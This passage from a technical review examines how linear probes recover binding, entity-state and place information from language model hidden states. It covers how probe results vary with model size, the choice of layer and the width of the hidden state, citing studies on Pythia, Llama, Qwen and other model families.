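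Nobody can observe a binding vector directly, but the difference between two of them is easy to estimate. Feng and Steinhardt collected hidden states from 500 texts with varying names and countries, and subtracted the average for the first country from the average for the second. The countries' identities cancel out, leaving c(1) − c(0). Adding this difference to the first country's hidden states and subtracting it from the second's should swap the tags and change nothing else. If the hypothesis is right, the model will then place Bob in Paris and Alice in Bangkok.

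The table gives results for LLaMA-30B. Each figure is the share of questions the model answers in agreement with the original text, corrected for the model's tendency to favour the country mentioned later.

| Change to the hidden states | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Exchange the countries' tags | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Exchange the people's tags | 0.00 | 0.01 |
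| Exchange both | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Random vectors of the same length, countries | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Random vectors of the same length, people | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Guessing between two countries would give 0.5, so a score near zero means the model almost always names the other person's city. Exchanging both sets of tags makes them match again, and the original answers return. The random vectors rule out the possibility that any change of this length would confuse the model. This is strong evidence that the model uses the tags, which a probe score alone cannot provide.

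Feng and Steinhardt then repeated the exchange with three pairs in Pythia and LLaMA models of different sizes, leaving out LLaMA-65B because of the computation required. The exchange worked better in larger models, and they found tags only in models that were large enough. They concluded that representations can become more structured with scale. But exchanging tags can change the answers systematically only if the model can answer the question, which also requires knowing the capital of Thailand. Some of the improvement with size could therefore come from better knowledge of capitals.

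The tags are fairly general. Feng and Steinhardt replaced the tags in a three-pair capitals text with tags estimated from a task about who likes which fruit. Accuracy was 0.80, compared with 0.88 for the capitals task's own tags and about 0.31 for random vectors. In one multiple-choice task, however, an instruction-tuned model with 13 billion parameters stored each option together with its letter, without a tag.

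Order seems to be the main difference between one tag and another. In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) used stories that list objects in boxes, such as the coffee in Box Z, the stone in Box M and the map in Box H. In a middle layer of Llama-2-7B, they found a direction along which the hidden state of a box's name moves steadily as the box comes later in the list. When they moved the hidden state of "Z" one step along this direction, the model answered that Box Z contained the stone, and after two steps it answered "the map". Some steps repeated or skipped an object. They found the same kind of direction in Llama-3, Qwen1.5 and Pythia, but the models they edited all had 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the result doesn't show how the direction changes with size.

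Tags also affect where a probe can find an attribute. The hidden state of "Bob" needs to hold only Bob's tag, so a probe might fail to find Thailand there even if the model answers every question correctly. The model may have retrieved the attribute by the last token of the question, so a probe is more likely to find it there.

### Probing bindings across the Pythia family

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, probed this last token in Pythia models. Each text assigns a one-token task to each of six entities, continues with distracting material, and ends by asking for one entity's task. A logistic regression on the hidden state at a fixed middle layer predicts the correct task from 25 options. Guessing among all 25 would give an accuracy of 0.04, but the baseline to beat is one in six, or 0.167, because a probe can reach that by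 detecting only which six tasks occur in the text.

By the end of training, the probes on Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M were at or barely above this baseline, while those on Pythia-1B, 1.4B and 6.9B reached accuracies between 0.65 and 0.71. Accuracy rose clearly during training at the three larger sizes but showed no significant trend at the two smaller ones.

The training data cannot explain the jump, because all Pythia models trained on the same text. Depth cannot explain it either, because the larger model has fewer layers (16 in Pythia-1B, 24 in Pythia-410M). Width is a more plausible explanation, because it doubles between these two models, and a classifier can separate its training examples more easily when it has more dimensions than examples. But width doubles again between Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-6.9B, where accuracy hardly changes.

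The case for a threshold still rests on few models, only two of which lie below the supposed threshold. Ravulapalli and Chadha excluded Pythia-2.8B because its published checkpoints contained duplicate weights, and their comparison does not include the 12B model. The plateau above the threshold may also depend on the procedure. A second implementation shared no analysis code with the first and used one layer chosen on separate data. Its probe on Pythia-1.4B reached 0.972, so a fixed middle layer misses much of what a probe can recover from this model. If the amount it misses varies with model size, it could hide a continued rise.

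In a harder test, Ravulapalli and Chadha trained another probe on Pythia-1.4B with one template for the assignments and the question, then tested it with a different template. On the 193 trials that the model itself answered wrongly, the probe's accuracy was 0.140, which is below the baseline. In another set of trials, for which they selected the layer separately, a probe had found the right task in 225 of the model's 272 errors, or 83%. The harder test also differed in using the final hidden state and only 20 training examples per task, so the cause of the drop is unclear. Still, there is no good evidence that the scores of 0.65 to 0.71 would hold with a different template.

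The probes find directions that affect the output. When the probe and the model disagreed, Ravulapalli and Chadha added a vector pointing from the model's choice towards the probe's. Measured across all trials, this raised the accuracy of Pythia-1.4B's answers from 0.323 to 0.753, and that of Pythia-6.9B's from 0.321 to 0.597. Adding random directions at the same strength corrected few errors. The larger model again had no advantage, before or after the intervention.

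They also report results for OLMo-2, another model family with public checkpoints. The probe ended at 2.33 times the baseline for the 1B model and 1.58 times for the 13B model. These scores fit the idea that size stops helping above a billion parameters. However, the code that produced them is missing, so nobody can check how the layers were chosen.

### Whether the threshold comes from the test

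A score can jump as models grow even if the ability it measures improves gradually. Suppose the number of bindings a model can handle grows smoothly with size. A test that always uses six bindings would be too hard for small models and easy for large ones, and most of the improvement would appear at sizes in between.

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, give a way to examine this explanation. They used the same kind of task but scored the models' answers instead of a probe, and varied the number of bindings, K. They then estimated K₅₀, the number at which a model's accuracy has fallen halfway from its level with one binding to chance. Among 11 models with up to 3 billion parameters, from four families, K₅₀ followed a power law in the number of parameters N:

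K₅₀ = c × N^0.82

Doubling a model's size multiplies its capacity by about 1.8. A smooth curve with no jump at a billion parameters fits these models moderately well (R² = 0.73).

The fitted line implies a K₅₀ of roughly 5 for a model with 410 million parameters, 11 for one with a billion and 25 for one with 2.8 billion. Six bindings would thus be slightly too many for the first model and manageable for the second. However, accuracy falls only gradually as bindings are added. Ravulapalli and Chadha describe the fall with the curve

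r(K) = 1 / (1 + (K / K₅₀)^β)

where r is the share of single-binding performance above chance that remains, and β sets the steepness. Their fitted values of β range from 0.5 to 1.8. With β at 1, the three models would retain about 46%, 64% and 81% of their performance at six bindings. That is a steady climb, while the Pythia probes jump from the baseline to about 0.7 and then level off. Smooth growth in capacity could sharpen the jump, but it doesn't seem to be enough to produce it.

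Pythia's own answers don't follow the power law closely either. In a broader, coarser sweep, Ravulapalli and Chadha recorded the smallest number of bindings at which accuracy fell below the halfway point.

| Family | Size | Bindings at which accuracy falls below halfway |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 410M | 3 |
| Pythia | 1.4B | 4 |
| Pythia | 2.8B | 6 |
| Pythia | 6.9B | 4 |
| Pythia | 12B | 4 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B | 3 |
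| Qwen2.5 | 1.5B | 10 |
| Qwen2.5 | 3B | 24 (the most the test could record) |
| Qwen2.5 | 7B | 16 |

Pythia's capacity barely changes over a 29-fold increase in parameters, and all five models are past the halfway point by six bindings. Yet probe results differ sharply between Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B. If both results hold, the threshold is in what a probe can recover from the last token, and it barely appears in the models' answers. Pythia-70M is a separate case because its accuracy with even one binding was only 0.070, against a chance level of 0.040.

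Other tests of model output show different patterns of improvement with size. Li, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for State Dynamics in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-2 models of 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters stories in which objects move between boxes. Accuracy rose with model size and fell as they added boxes and moves. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) covers all eight Pythia sizes and, as its title states, finds that entity tracking emerges below a billion parameters. Because the threshold changes with the task and the scoring method, model size alone cannot determine it.

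Training also matters a great deal. In the capacity sweep, OPT-6.7B reached 24, the highest value the test could record, while Pythia-6.9B reached 4. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, kept the size of their networks fixed and varied the training data. They trained the networks from scratch to complete patterns such as ABA and ABB, then exchanged the internal vectors that mark an item's role. The exchange almost never changed the answer to the one the other pattern requires when the networks had trained on 200 different examples, but it always did when they had trained on 100,000 or more. On a separate task of matching entities to attributes, the diversity of the data also determined whether tags like those of Feng and Steinhardt appeared.

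These were small networks trained on artificial sequences, so they are only loosely comparable to language models. They do show that a binding mechanism can appear abruptly without any change in size. This cannot account for the jump within Pythia, whose models share their training text, but it may help explain why other families have thresholds at different sizes or none at all.

### When the decoder does the tracking

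A more powerful decoder can remove the effect of model size. *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (Liu, 2026) uses stories about four people, three objects and six rooms from bAbI, a collection of simple synthetic texts. In one example, Mary picks up a football in the kitchen and walks to the garden. The football is now in the garden too, although the sentence about her walk doesn't mention it. Liu recorded the hidden state at the end of every sentence and tried to recover each object's location at that point.

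To compare model sizes, Liu used a three-step decoder. First, a small neural network uses each sentence's hidden state to score where each person might be, who might hold each object, and how these facts might change at that sentence. Second, a conditional random field, which scores whole sequences, picks the most likely sequence of events. Third, a fixed rule places each object with its holder, or leaves it where it was if nobody holds it.

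| Input | Decoder | Object locations correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B hidden states | Three-step decoder | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B hidden states | Three-step decoder | 98.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B hidden states | Three-step decoder | 98.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B hidden states | Three-step decoder | 98.1% |
| Input embeddings of each sentence | Three-step decoder | 98.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B hidden states | Linear probe | 42.0% |

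The decoder does just as well with input embeddings (fifth row), which are the vectors a model starts from, before any layer has combined information from different words. It needs only to learn from each sentence that Mary picked something up or went somewhere, and can then track the objects itself. Its score therefore hardly depends on what the language model has computed, so the first four rows don't show that a model with half a billion parameters tracks objects as well as one with 7 billion.

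The sequence of static word embeddings for a story contains all the information about where an object is, although no single embedding contains any of it. A probe's success therefore shows that it relies on the model's own computation only if the probe cannot combine sentences. The linear probe cannot, because it sees one hidden state at a time. Its score of 42.0% is therefore more informative about the model's computation, though less impressive, and it never recovered a whole story without an error. Liu reports linear-probe results only for the 7B model, so the experiment leaves open whether a linear probe would do better as models grow.

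The choice of probe also affects accuracy far more than the choice of model. On the same hidden states from Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy ranges from 42.0% to over 99% depending on the probe, while the four model sizes differ by at most 0.7 points. A comparison of model sizes therefore needs to use the same probe for every model, and that probe needs to be too simple to solve the task from the words alone.

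### All the boxes, or only the one in the question

Even a suitable probe will fail if the model doesn't store the information it is meant to recover. Tang and colleagues tested whether language models keep a running record of all seven boxes in a story, as a person might. They used the two sets of linear classifiers described earlier, one for the location of every object and one for the contents of the box in the question.

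In CodeLlama-13B, a model trained largely on program code, the classifiers for all boxes stayed below 0.3 accuracy on the objects mentioned in the story, where chance was about 0.12. The classifiers for the queried box reached nearly 0.9, where chance was about 0.5. A third set, which detected only whether the story had mentioned an object, also scored highly. The last hidden state thus contains information about all the objects, but that information is not sorted by box.

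The figure of 0.9 somewhat overstates how well the classifiers do, because most of the objects in a story are not in the queried box. Tang and colleagues also found that the classifiers identified 63% of the objects in the box, and that 57% of the objects they placed there were actually in it. The state of the queried box is clearly present, but the classifiers recover it imperfectly.

The classifiers for all boxes also do poorly on Llama-3.1-70B, even though it is much better at the task than CodeLlama-13B. With two worked examples in the prompt, Llama-3.1-70B gave the exact contents of the box 91.3% of the time after one change to that box, compared with 16.1% for CodeLlama-13B. After seven changes, the figures were 57.3% and 6.9%. Evidently, a model can get better at tracking even if a linear probe can't recover the contents of every box from its last hidden state.

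The record might instead be spread over the story, with each box's current contents stored where an instruction last mentions that box. Tang and colleagues trained classifiers on the models' hidden states at the box numbers in those instructions. With CodeLlama-13B, the classifiers found 29% of the objects actually in the box, and only 13% of the objects they predicted were correct. With Llama-3.1-70B, they found 51%, but still only 15% of their predictions were correct. The two models also differ in training and numerical precision, so the improvement may not be due to size.

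Low probe scores are weak evidence that a model lacks a representation, but interventions support the same conclusion. Oh and Demberg studied the story of the rabbit and the sock in four Gemma and Llama models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. They copied hidden states between matched versions of the story and checked which copies changed the answer. Information about the sock reached the answer directly from the story's first mention of it. If the models had updated their record straight after the swap, that information should have come through Box R. The models applied the swap mainly at the end, once the question had made clear which box mattered.

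A probing result from Ravulapalli and Chadha fits this account. On box stories, their probes recovered the location given at the start with an accuracy of 0.54 to 0.87, but the location after the changes with only 0.00 to 0.29.

These findings need not contradict the earlier ones from BART and T5. The encoders of those models process the text in both directions, so the hidden states of the words that introduce a beaker can reflect everything that happens to it later. In a decoder such as Llama, the hidden state of an early mention cannot reflect later events. The model has to combine the relevant changes at some later token, and it seems to do so only after the question appears.

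Tang and colleagues found that models handle the removal of an object partly by making that object a less likely answer in general, so removing an apple from one box can lower the chance that the model names an apple in a different box. They saw this in most of the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models they tested.

For comparing model sizes, it is therefore more useful to probe for the answer to a particular question, at the token where the model is about to give it. A probe for the contents of all the boxes would probably show similarly low accuracy at every size, because the models don't keep a record of them all. None of these studies ran the queried-box probe on several sizes of one model family. The closest substitute is the Pythia experiment, which used plain bindings that never change.

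## Which layers hold the representations at each size

When researchers compare probe scores between two models, the result depends on which layer they take from each. The choice matters little for places and dates as long as the layer is in the second half of the model, but it can completely change the result for entity state.

### From name fragments to facts

Gurnee and Tegmark found that probes for space and time improve over the first half of the layers and then plateau, and the same pattern appears in other model families. When Chen and colleagues fitted linear probes to DeBERTa-v2, the error stopped falling at around layer 12 of the 24 they plotted. Their GPT-Neo maps from layer 12 and the last layer look much alike.

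Part of the rise comes from combining the tokens that make up a name. Pythia's tokenizer splits 97% of the place and person names into more than one token, with a median of three, according to *World Properties without World Models*. Before the first layer, the last token's vector represents only the final fragment. For "Canary Islands" that could be "Islands", which hundreds of other names share. Attention in the early layers adds information from the earlier fragments, a step that researchers call detokenization. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect that writing names in capitals lowers probe scores because it interferes with this step.

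Combining the tokens of a name accounts for the smaller part of the rise in R², since averaging their input embeddings gives only 0.52 to 0.60. Most of the rise comes from what the model does next, including retrieving facts about the place in the early and middle layers. This happens before any question about the place appears. Gurnee and Tegmark point out that a model that reads from left to right does better if it prepares each name for whatever question might follow.

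Experiments on how layers affect later tokens suggest why this preparation ends near the middle. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, gave Llama-3.1-70B maths problems and skipped one layer at a time, only for the earlier tokens. This changed the computation at later tokens considerably when the skipped layer was in the first half, but barely when it was in the second half, except for a few layers at the top. They concluded that the second half mainly refines the prediction of the next token.

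In a transformer, a later token at layer 30 can use only the information that earlier tokens' hidden states contain when they reach that layer. A location should therefore be in the name's hidden state by about the middle of the model if later words are to use it. This inference extends a finding about maths problems to place names, but it fits the curves well. Csordás and colleagues also found that layers in the second half mostly strengthen what the hidden state already contains, while many in the first half partly cancel it. That may be why probe scores level off after the midpoint instead of falling.

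### Relative and absolute depth

Gurnee and Tegmark compared the Llama-2 models at 60% depth, which is layer 19 of 32 in the 7B model, layer 24 of 40 in the 13B model and layer 48 of 80 in the 70B model. Using layer 19 throughout would have understated the benefit of size, because in the 70B model that layer is at 24% depth, where R² is still rising.

Relative depth is the right scale only if larger models stretch the same stages over more layers. The published curves suggest that they do, because the plateau begins roughly halfway through models with anything from 12 to 80 layers. If models instead needed a fixed number of layers to look up a place, the 70B model would reach its plateau after about 16 layers, as the 7B model does. That is 20% of its depth, which would leave 64 layers for other work. However, Gurnee and Tegmark give no exact starting point for each model, so a modest shift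 with size could have gone unnoticed.

Csordás and colleagues tested this more directly by fitting linear maps that predict the hidden states at each layer of a deep Qwen model from those at each layer of a shallow one. The two models were trained independently but share a vocabulary. Layers at the same relative depth matched best. If the deep model had done the same computation in the same number of layers and then gone further, layer 10 would have matched layer 10, and the deep model's last layers would have had no good match. The maps predict the whole hidden state, not geography specifically, but this is the best evidence that a larger model spreads the same computation over more layers.

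Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Concept Depth*, probed nine models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families for yes-or-no properties, such as whether a statement about a city is true or a film review is positive. They found instead that where accuracy rose substantially with depth, it tended to converge at relatively earlier layers in the larger models of a family. The Qwen models were an exception on two of the nine datasets, and on one of these, about coin flips, accuracy converged later in the larger models.

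Their definition of convergence, which requires accuracy to change by less than 3% from one layer to the next, may account for some of this. (The printed formula takes the last layer that meets this condition, which on a flat curve would always be near the end, so the early points they report presumably mark where the flat stretch begins.) A limit on the change per layer makes deeper models appear to converge earlier. Suppose accuracy climbs evenly from 0.60 to 0.90 over the first half of two models. With 24 layers, it gains 0.025 per layer, and the relative change first drops below 3% at layer 11. With 40 layers, it gains 0.015 per layer, a relative change of 2.5% at the first step. The deeper model would therefore count as converged from the start, although the two curves are identical in relative depth.

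A fixed target score has a similar effect. Suppose R² climbs evenly from 0.5 to 0.8 over the first half of a small model and from 0.5 to 0.9 over the first half of a large one. The large model reaches 0.75 at 31% depth and the small one at 42%, because the large model's representation is better, even though both scores stop climbing at the same relative depth. If the large model has 80 layers and the small one has 32, the large model reaches 0.75 later in absolute terms, at layer 25 instead of layer 14. A claim that larger models represent something "earlier" therefore needs to specify both the depth scale (relative or absolute) and the criterion.

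### Why studies name different best layers

Three studies that used the same list of world places seem to conflict on which layers best represent location. Gurnee and Tegmark found that probe accuracy levelled off from about the middle layer. *World Properties without World Models* selected layer 24 of 32 for places in both Pythia-2.8B and Llama-2-7B. Godey and colleagues found that the last layer was generally the best.

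All three results can come from the same curve. Where the curve plateaus, the layers have nearly equal scores, so small differences determine which layer scores highest. *World Properties without World Models* also reports scores at layer 19, which was chosen in advance for other tests.

| Model | Property | R² at layer 19 | R² at the selected layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | Latitude / longitude | 0.75 / 0.79 | 0.76 / 0.79 (layer 24) |
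| Llama-2-7B | Latitude / longitude | 0.89 / 0.89 | 0.88 / 0.88 (layer 24) |
| Pythia-2.8B | Year of death | 0.68 | 0.70 (layer 28) |
| Llama-2-7B | Year of death | 0.78 | 0.78 (layer 24) |

The two columns come from different splits of the data, so a difference of 0.01 means little. Probing a layer five to nine layers away changes R² by at most 0.02. The selection also considered only ten depths, six of them from layer 16 onward, so layer 24 is just the best of six nearly equal candidates.

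Godey and colleagues found that probes did best on the last layer in model after model. Chance alone would scatter the best layer along the plateau, so accuracy must still rise slightly toward the last layer. Some of the models they tested were very small, and a model with few layers may still be retrieving facts near its end.

The penalty in ridge regression could also produce a slope. Multiplying every hidden state by a constant c affects the predictions in the same way as dividing λ by c². Csordás and colleagues found that hidden states grow rapidly in length through the layers of Llama-3.1-70B, and they expect this in any model of the same general design. If the length triples between two layers, a fixed λ penalises the later layer only a ninth as much. A λ that is slightly too strong for the middle layers would then make the last layer look better. Gurnee and Tegmark avoided this by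 tuning λ, as did *World Properties without World Models* for each layer it probed. Godey and colleagues describe no such tuning, so the penalty may have contributed to their result.

The disagreement has little bearing on whether larger models give better maps. If scores along a plateau are nearly equal, probes at 60%, 75% and 100% depth will show about the same improvement with model size. But the best-scoring layer is a poor guide to where a model forms its map. The first layer to score within a small margin of the maximum would be more informative.

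### Best depth for other properties

Much of the evidence on which layers are best to probe at each model size concerns properties other than space, time and entity state. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) probed 11 models for whether an answer is correct, using questions that invite common misconceptions. The table counts layers from one.

| Model | Parameters | Best layer | Relative depth | AUROC |
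|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124M | 12 of 12 | 100% | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 355M | 24 of 24 | 100% | 0.84 |
| GPT-2 Large | 774M | 36 of 36 | 100% | 0.84 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1B | 9 of 16 | 56% | 0.93 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.5B | 17 of 28 | 61% | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2B | 16 of 26 | 62% | 0.93 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3B | 13 of 28 | 46% | 0.97 |
| Qwen2-7B | 7B | 21 of 28 | 75% | 0.94 |
| Mistral-7B | 7B | 24 of 32 | 75% | 0.92 |
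| Llama-3.1-8B | 8B | 17 of 32 | 53% | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 14B | 33 of 48 | 69% | 0.95 |

The best layer is at the end of the smallest models and closer to the middle of larger ones, but this shift could easily be due to the age and training of GPT-2. All the models below a billion parameters are GPT-2 models, so the table cannot separate size from family. Within GPT-2, the best layer stays at the end despite a sixfold increase in parameters. Among the Llama models, the best depth goes from 56% to 46% and back up to 53%. The Qwen models, which span two generations, go from 61% to 75% and then 69%.

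In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) also found no clear shift with size. They probed nine Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on 24 text classification tasks. Probes worked best about 70% of the way through the layers in Qwen3 and about 50% in the other two families, and the best depth stayed between 50% and 70% across sizes.

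These depths are for the output of a normalization step that rescales the hidden state before each layer's feedforward network. This output generally gave better scores than the hidden state itself. For the hidden state, accuracy at 60% depth was within 1.3 percentage points of last-layer accuracy in all nine models. This is another nearly flat curve, although the probes here used an average over all the tokens of a text rather than a single token.

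The best layer to probe also varies between properties within one model. In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained probes on what each layer adds to the hidden state. They tested whether a probe could recognise a short word pattern, such as "cat dog dog cat", when it was made of different words. Recognition of the pattern improved in the middle layers, while a probe for the identity of the word became less accurate there.

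### Where the answer appears in a story

At the last token of the box stories from Tang and colleagues, roughly layers 15 to 25 of CodeLlama-13B's 40 layers use information about an object's position in the story. Attention in later layers then picks out the object, so the contents of the queried box are most readable near the final layers. A location becomes readable in earlier layers, at the end of a place name.

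In two studies, larger models did not seem to use their extra layers to carry out extra steps. Tang and colleagues trained classifiers to recover what the queried box held before its most recent changes. If the model applied the changes in sequence, the older contents would be most readable in earlier layers. They found no such order in CodeLlama-13B or in Llama-3.1-70B, which has twice as many layers. Csordás and colleagues similarly found that Llama models did not use deeper layers for questions that needed more reasoning steps.

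Probing the last layer can also give poor results. In Pythia-1.4B, Ravulapalli and Chadha found that a probe for bindings scored about 0.38 on the final hidden state, 2.3 times the baseline of 0.167. The best layer scored 0.317 higher, at about 0.70. The gap between the best and final layers widened steadily over the seven training checkpoints they examined. Unlike the scores for places, those for bindings fall substantially before the final layer.

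The model's own answers in a similar test were right about 32% of the time, close to the final layer's 0.38. Perhaps the last hidden state mostly reflects the answer the model is about to give, right or wrong, while an earlier layer still has the correct binding in an easily readable form. Ravulapalli and Chadha caution that the gap does not show that information has disappeared, since it may just be harder to read with a linear probe.

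This result is hard to reconcile with the late peak in CodeLlama-13B. The models differ in size and training, and one experiment tracked changing boxes while the other used fixed bindings. Ravulapalli and Chadha report the gap for only one size, so nobody knows whether it grows with scale. If it does, probing only the last layer could miss most of an improvement in larger models.

### Choosing a layer without favouring deep models

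A common shortcut is to probe every layer, score each probe on the test set, and report the highest score. This inflates the result because the highest score is usually partly due to chance, and deeper models have more layers that could score well by chance.

Suppose all L layers of a model are equally good, and their test scores vary independently around the true value with standard deviation σ. The highest score will then exceed the true value by an amount that grows with L. The last column of the table applies this to a probe with a true accuracy of 0.70 tested on 400 items, which makes σ about 0.023.

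| Layers | Expected excess of the highest score | Excess in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.27σ | 0.029 |
| 16 | 1.77σ | 0.040 |
| 36 | 2.12σ | 0.049 |
| 80 | 2.43σ | 0.056 |

An 80-layer model would thus appear 0.027 better than a 6-layer model with the same representation. The true bias is usually smaller, because neighbouring layers have similar hidden states and all layers are tested on the same items, so their errors tend to coincide. The bias also shrinks as the test set grows. With nearly 8,000 test places and an R² near 0.88, σ is about 0.003, and the difference between 32 and 80 layers would add about 0.001. The rise of 0.030 from Llama-2-7B to 70B is far too large to come from this bias, and Gurnee and Tegmark's figures at a fixed 60% depth avoid it. Entity-state experiments are more prone to it because they often have only a few hundred test items.

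Ravulapalli and Chadha excluded one of their own earlier plots of Pythia models because they had chosen the best layer by test accuracy. Odonnat and colleagues call their best-layer scores "oracle" results and treat them as upper bounds.

The remedy is to choose the layer on validation data kept separate from the training and test data. *World Properties without World Models* fitted a probe at each candidate layer on 80% of the training names and used the other 20% to choose the layer. It then refitted the chosen layer's probe on all the training names and scored it once on the test set. Cho and colleagues repeated this kind of selection inside each round of cross-validation and found a bias of only 0.005 for Qwen2-7B and −0.026 for GPT-2 Large. They call this negligible, which is fair for a property that probes detect with an AUROC above 0.8, but 0.026 is as large as many differences between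 neighbouring model sizes.

Fixing a relative depth in advance also removes the bias and is simpler, but the chosen depth may suit some sizes better than others, which can change the apparent benefit of scale. As an example, the table uses Odonnat and colleagues' results for hidden states to show how many percentage points of classification accuracy each family gains from its smallest to its largest tested model.

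| Family | Sizes compared | Gain at the last layer | Gain at 60% depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 1.7B to 8B | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Llama 3 | 1B to 8B | 3.3 | 5.8 |
| Gemma 3 | 1B to 12B | 2.4 | 3.3 |

For Llama 3, the benefit of size is three-quarters larger at 60% depth than at the last layer, even though no model's score differs by more than 1.3 points between the two. The small model scores slightly higher at the last layer and the large one slightly higher at 60% depth, so both differences widen the gap at 60% depth. Even when scores vary little across layers, the choice of layer can therefore change the measured benefit of size considerably, especially when that benefit is only a few points.

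## How a wider hidden state can raise a probe's score

A linear probe has one weight for each component of the hidden state, so a latitude probe has 4,096 weights on Llama-2-7B and 8,192 on Llama-2-70B. The larger model's higher score might come from the probe's extra weights rather than from a better representation of latitude in the model. In *No Training Required*, Wieting and Kiela (2019) raised the same objection to comparing sentence vectors of different lengths. A classifier on the longer vector has more parameters, which they call an "unfair advantage".

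More weights do not help by themselves, though. What matters is what the extra components contain.

### Components that carry no information

Suppose the hidden states were pure noise, with p components for each of n training places. The probe's predictions for those places would then lie in a p-dimensional subspace of an n-dimensional space with one dimension per place. Because this subspace is unrelated to the true latitudes, it captures p/n of their variance on average, so a regression without a penalty reaches a training R² of about p/n.

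On new places, the weights that produced this fit are just chance values that add error. If the components are independent with variance 1 and the latitudes have variance σ², each weight has a variance of roughly σ²/n when p is small compared with n. The p weights together add an error of about σ²p/n to each new prediction. As p approaches n, the fit becomes less stable and the added error grows faster:

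added error = σ² × (p/n) / (1 − p/n)

*Mitigating multiple descents* (2022) gives this function as x/(1 − x). It increases as x goes from 0 to 1 and equals 1 at x = 0.5, where fitting noise doubles the error.

The same reasoning applies when some components are useful, and σ² is then the variance that the best possible weights would leave unexplained. The training error is about σ²(1 − p/n) and the held-out error about σ²/(1 − p/n). The table applies these formulas to the world dataset, which has about 31,700 training places. The last two rows start from an unpenalised probe with a held-out R² of 0.881 and add 4,096 useless components.

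| | 4,096 components | 8,192 components |
|---|---|---|
| p/n | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| Noise only, training R² | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| Noise only, held-out R² | −0.15 | −0.35 |
| Useful components plus noise, training R² | 0.910 | 0.923 |
| Useful components plus noise, held-out R² | 0.881 | 0.860 |

Extra hidden dimensions that carry no useful information raise a probe's score on the places it was trained on and lower its score on new ones. Gurnee and Tegmark scored their probes on new places and found a rise from 0.881 to 0.911, so such dimensions cannot have caused it.

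Their probes also had a tuned ridge penalty, which limits the harm from extra width. According to *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019), ridge regression with the best λ has a lower error than unpenalised regression at every ratio of components to examples. But even a tuned penalty does not make useless components reduce the error. *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2024) reports that if the components are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the error still rises with that ratio at the best λ.

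The best λ depends on width. In the same simple setting, *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (2020) derives it as dσ²/‖β‖², where β is the vector of true weights. Doubling the width by adding useless components therefore doubles the best λ, so a λ tuned on a narrow model would be too small for a wide one and understate its score.

Braun's simulations show the same effect in a classifier. Braun gave ridge probes blocks of features that separated two groups of items equally well in principle. Accuracy on held-out items fell from 0.652 with 96 features to 0.609 with 400 and 0.570 with 1,200, where chance is 0.5. In *Does My Representation Capture X?*, Ferreira, Rozanova and colleagues (2021) also warn that a narrow representation can look better than a wide one because it reaches its best accuracy with a simpler probe. They advise comparing representations of the same size where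 possible.

Godey and colleagues' check, which joined each hidden state to a copy of itself, cannot rule out every effect of width. For a ridge probe, adding a copy is equivalent to halving λ and provides no new information, while the extra components of a wider model are not copies and may provide some.

### Random functions of the name

A linear probe that sees only which words are in a name must add up one contribution per word. "York" would pull the prediction towards northern England, and "New" would shift every name by the same amount, although New York, New Delhi and New Zealand lie in very different places. One extra component could solve the problem for New York. If each word is coded as 1 when it is present and 0 when it is absent, then

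max(0, new + york − 1)

is 1 only when both words occur. The probe can give this component its own weight, which also improves predictions for held-out names such as "New York Botanical Garden".

Even a network with random weights, which has learned nothing about geography, can have components like this. Each of its neurons computes an arbitrary nonlinear function of the words. Few of these functions will pick out New York exactly, but a weighted sum of thousands of them can come close. A wider network gives the probe more functions to combine.

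Simon, Karkada and colleagues (2023), in *More is Better in Modern Machine Learning*, analyse this situation as random feature regression. This method draws k random weight vectors, uses each to compute one function of the input, and fits a ridge regression on the k results. They show that the expected error on new items falls as k grows, for any task, provided λ is tuned. The proof treats the random functions as if they were Gaussian variables, but its predictions agree well with their experiments on real data. Extra width therefore raises the held-out score of a probe on random functions, whereas it lowers the score of a probe on noise, even though the two probes have the same number of weights at any given width.

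Their analysis also indicates that width should matter most when training examples far outnumber hidden dimensions. It splits the target into independent patterns and measures how much of each the regression learns, from 0 to 1. These amounts cannot add up to more than the smaller of n and k. The world dataset has 31,700 training places, so width would be the limit, and doubling it from 4,096 to 8,192 would double the maximum total. With only a few hundred labelled examples, the number of labels would be the limit instead. This is only a rough guide, because hidden states in a trained model are not random functions.

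Wieting and Kiela measured how much random functions can add to a classifier's accuracy. They multiplied pretrained 300-component word vectors by a random matrix to get 4,096 components each. They combined the vectors for the words in each sentence, for example by taking the largest value of each component, and trained a classifier on the result. The table compares its accuracy with that of a classifier trained on the original 300 components.

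| Property | 300 components | 4,096 components |
|---|---|---|
| Type of question | 81.5% | 88.8% |
| Which of 1,000 words the sentence contains | 87.5% | 97.1% |
| Top-level grammatical structure | 62.7% | 71.3% |
| Whether two neighbouring words have swapped places | 50.0% | 49.8% |

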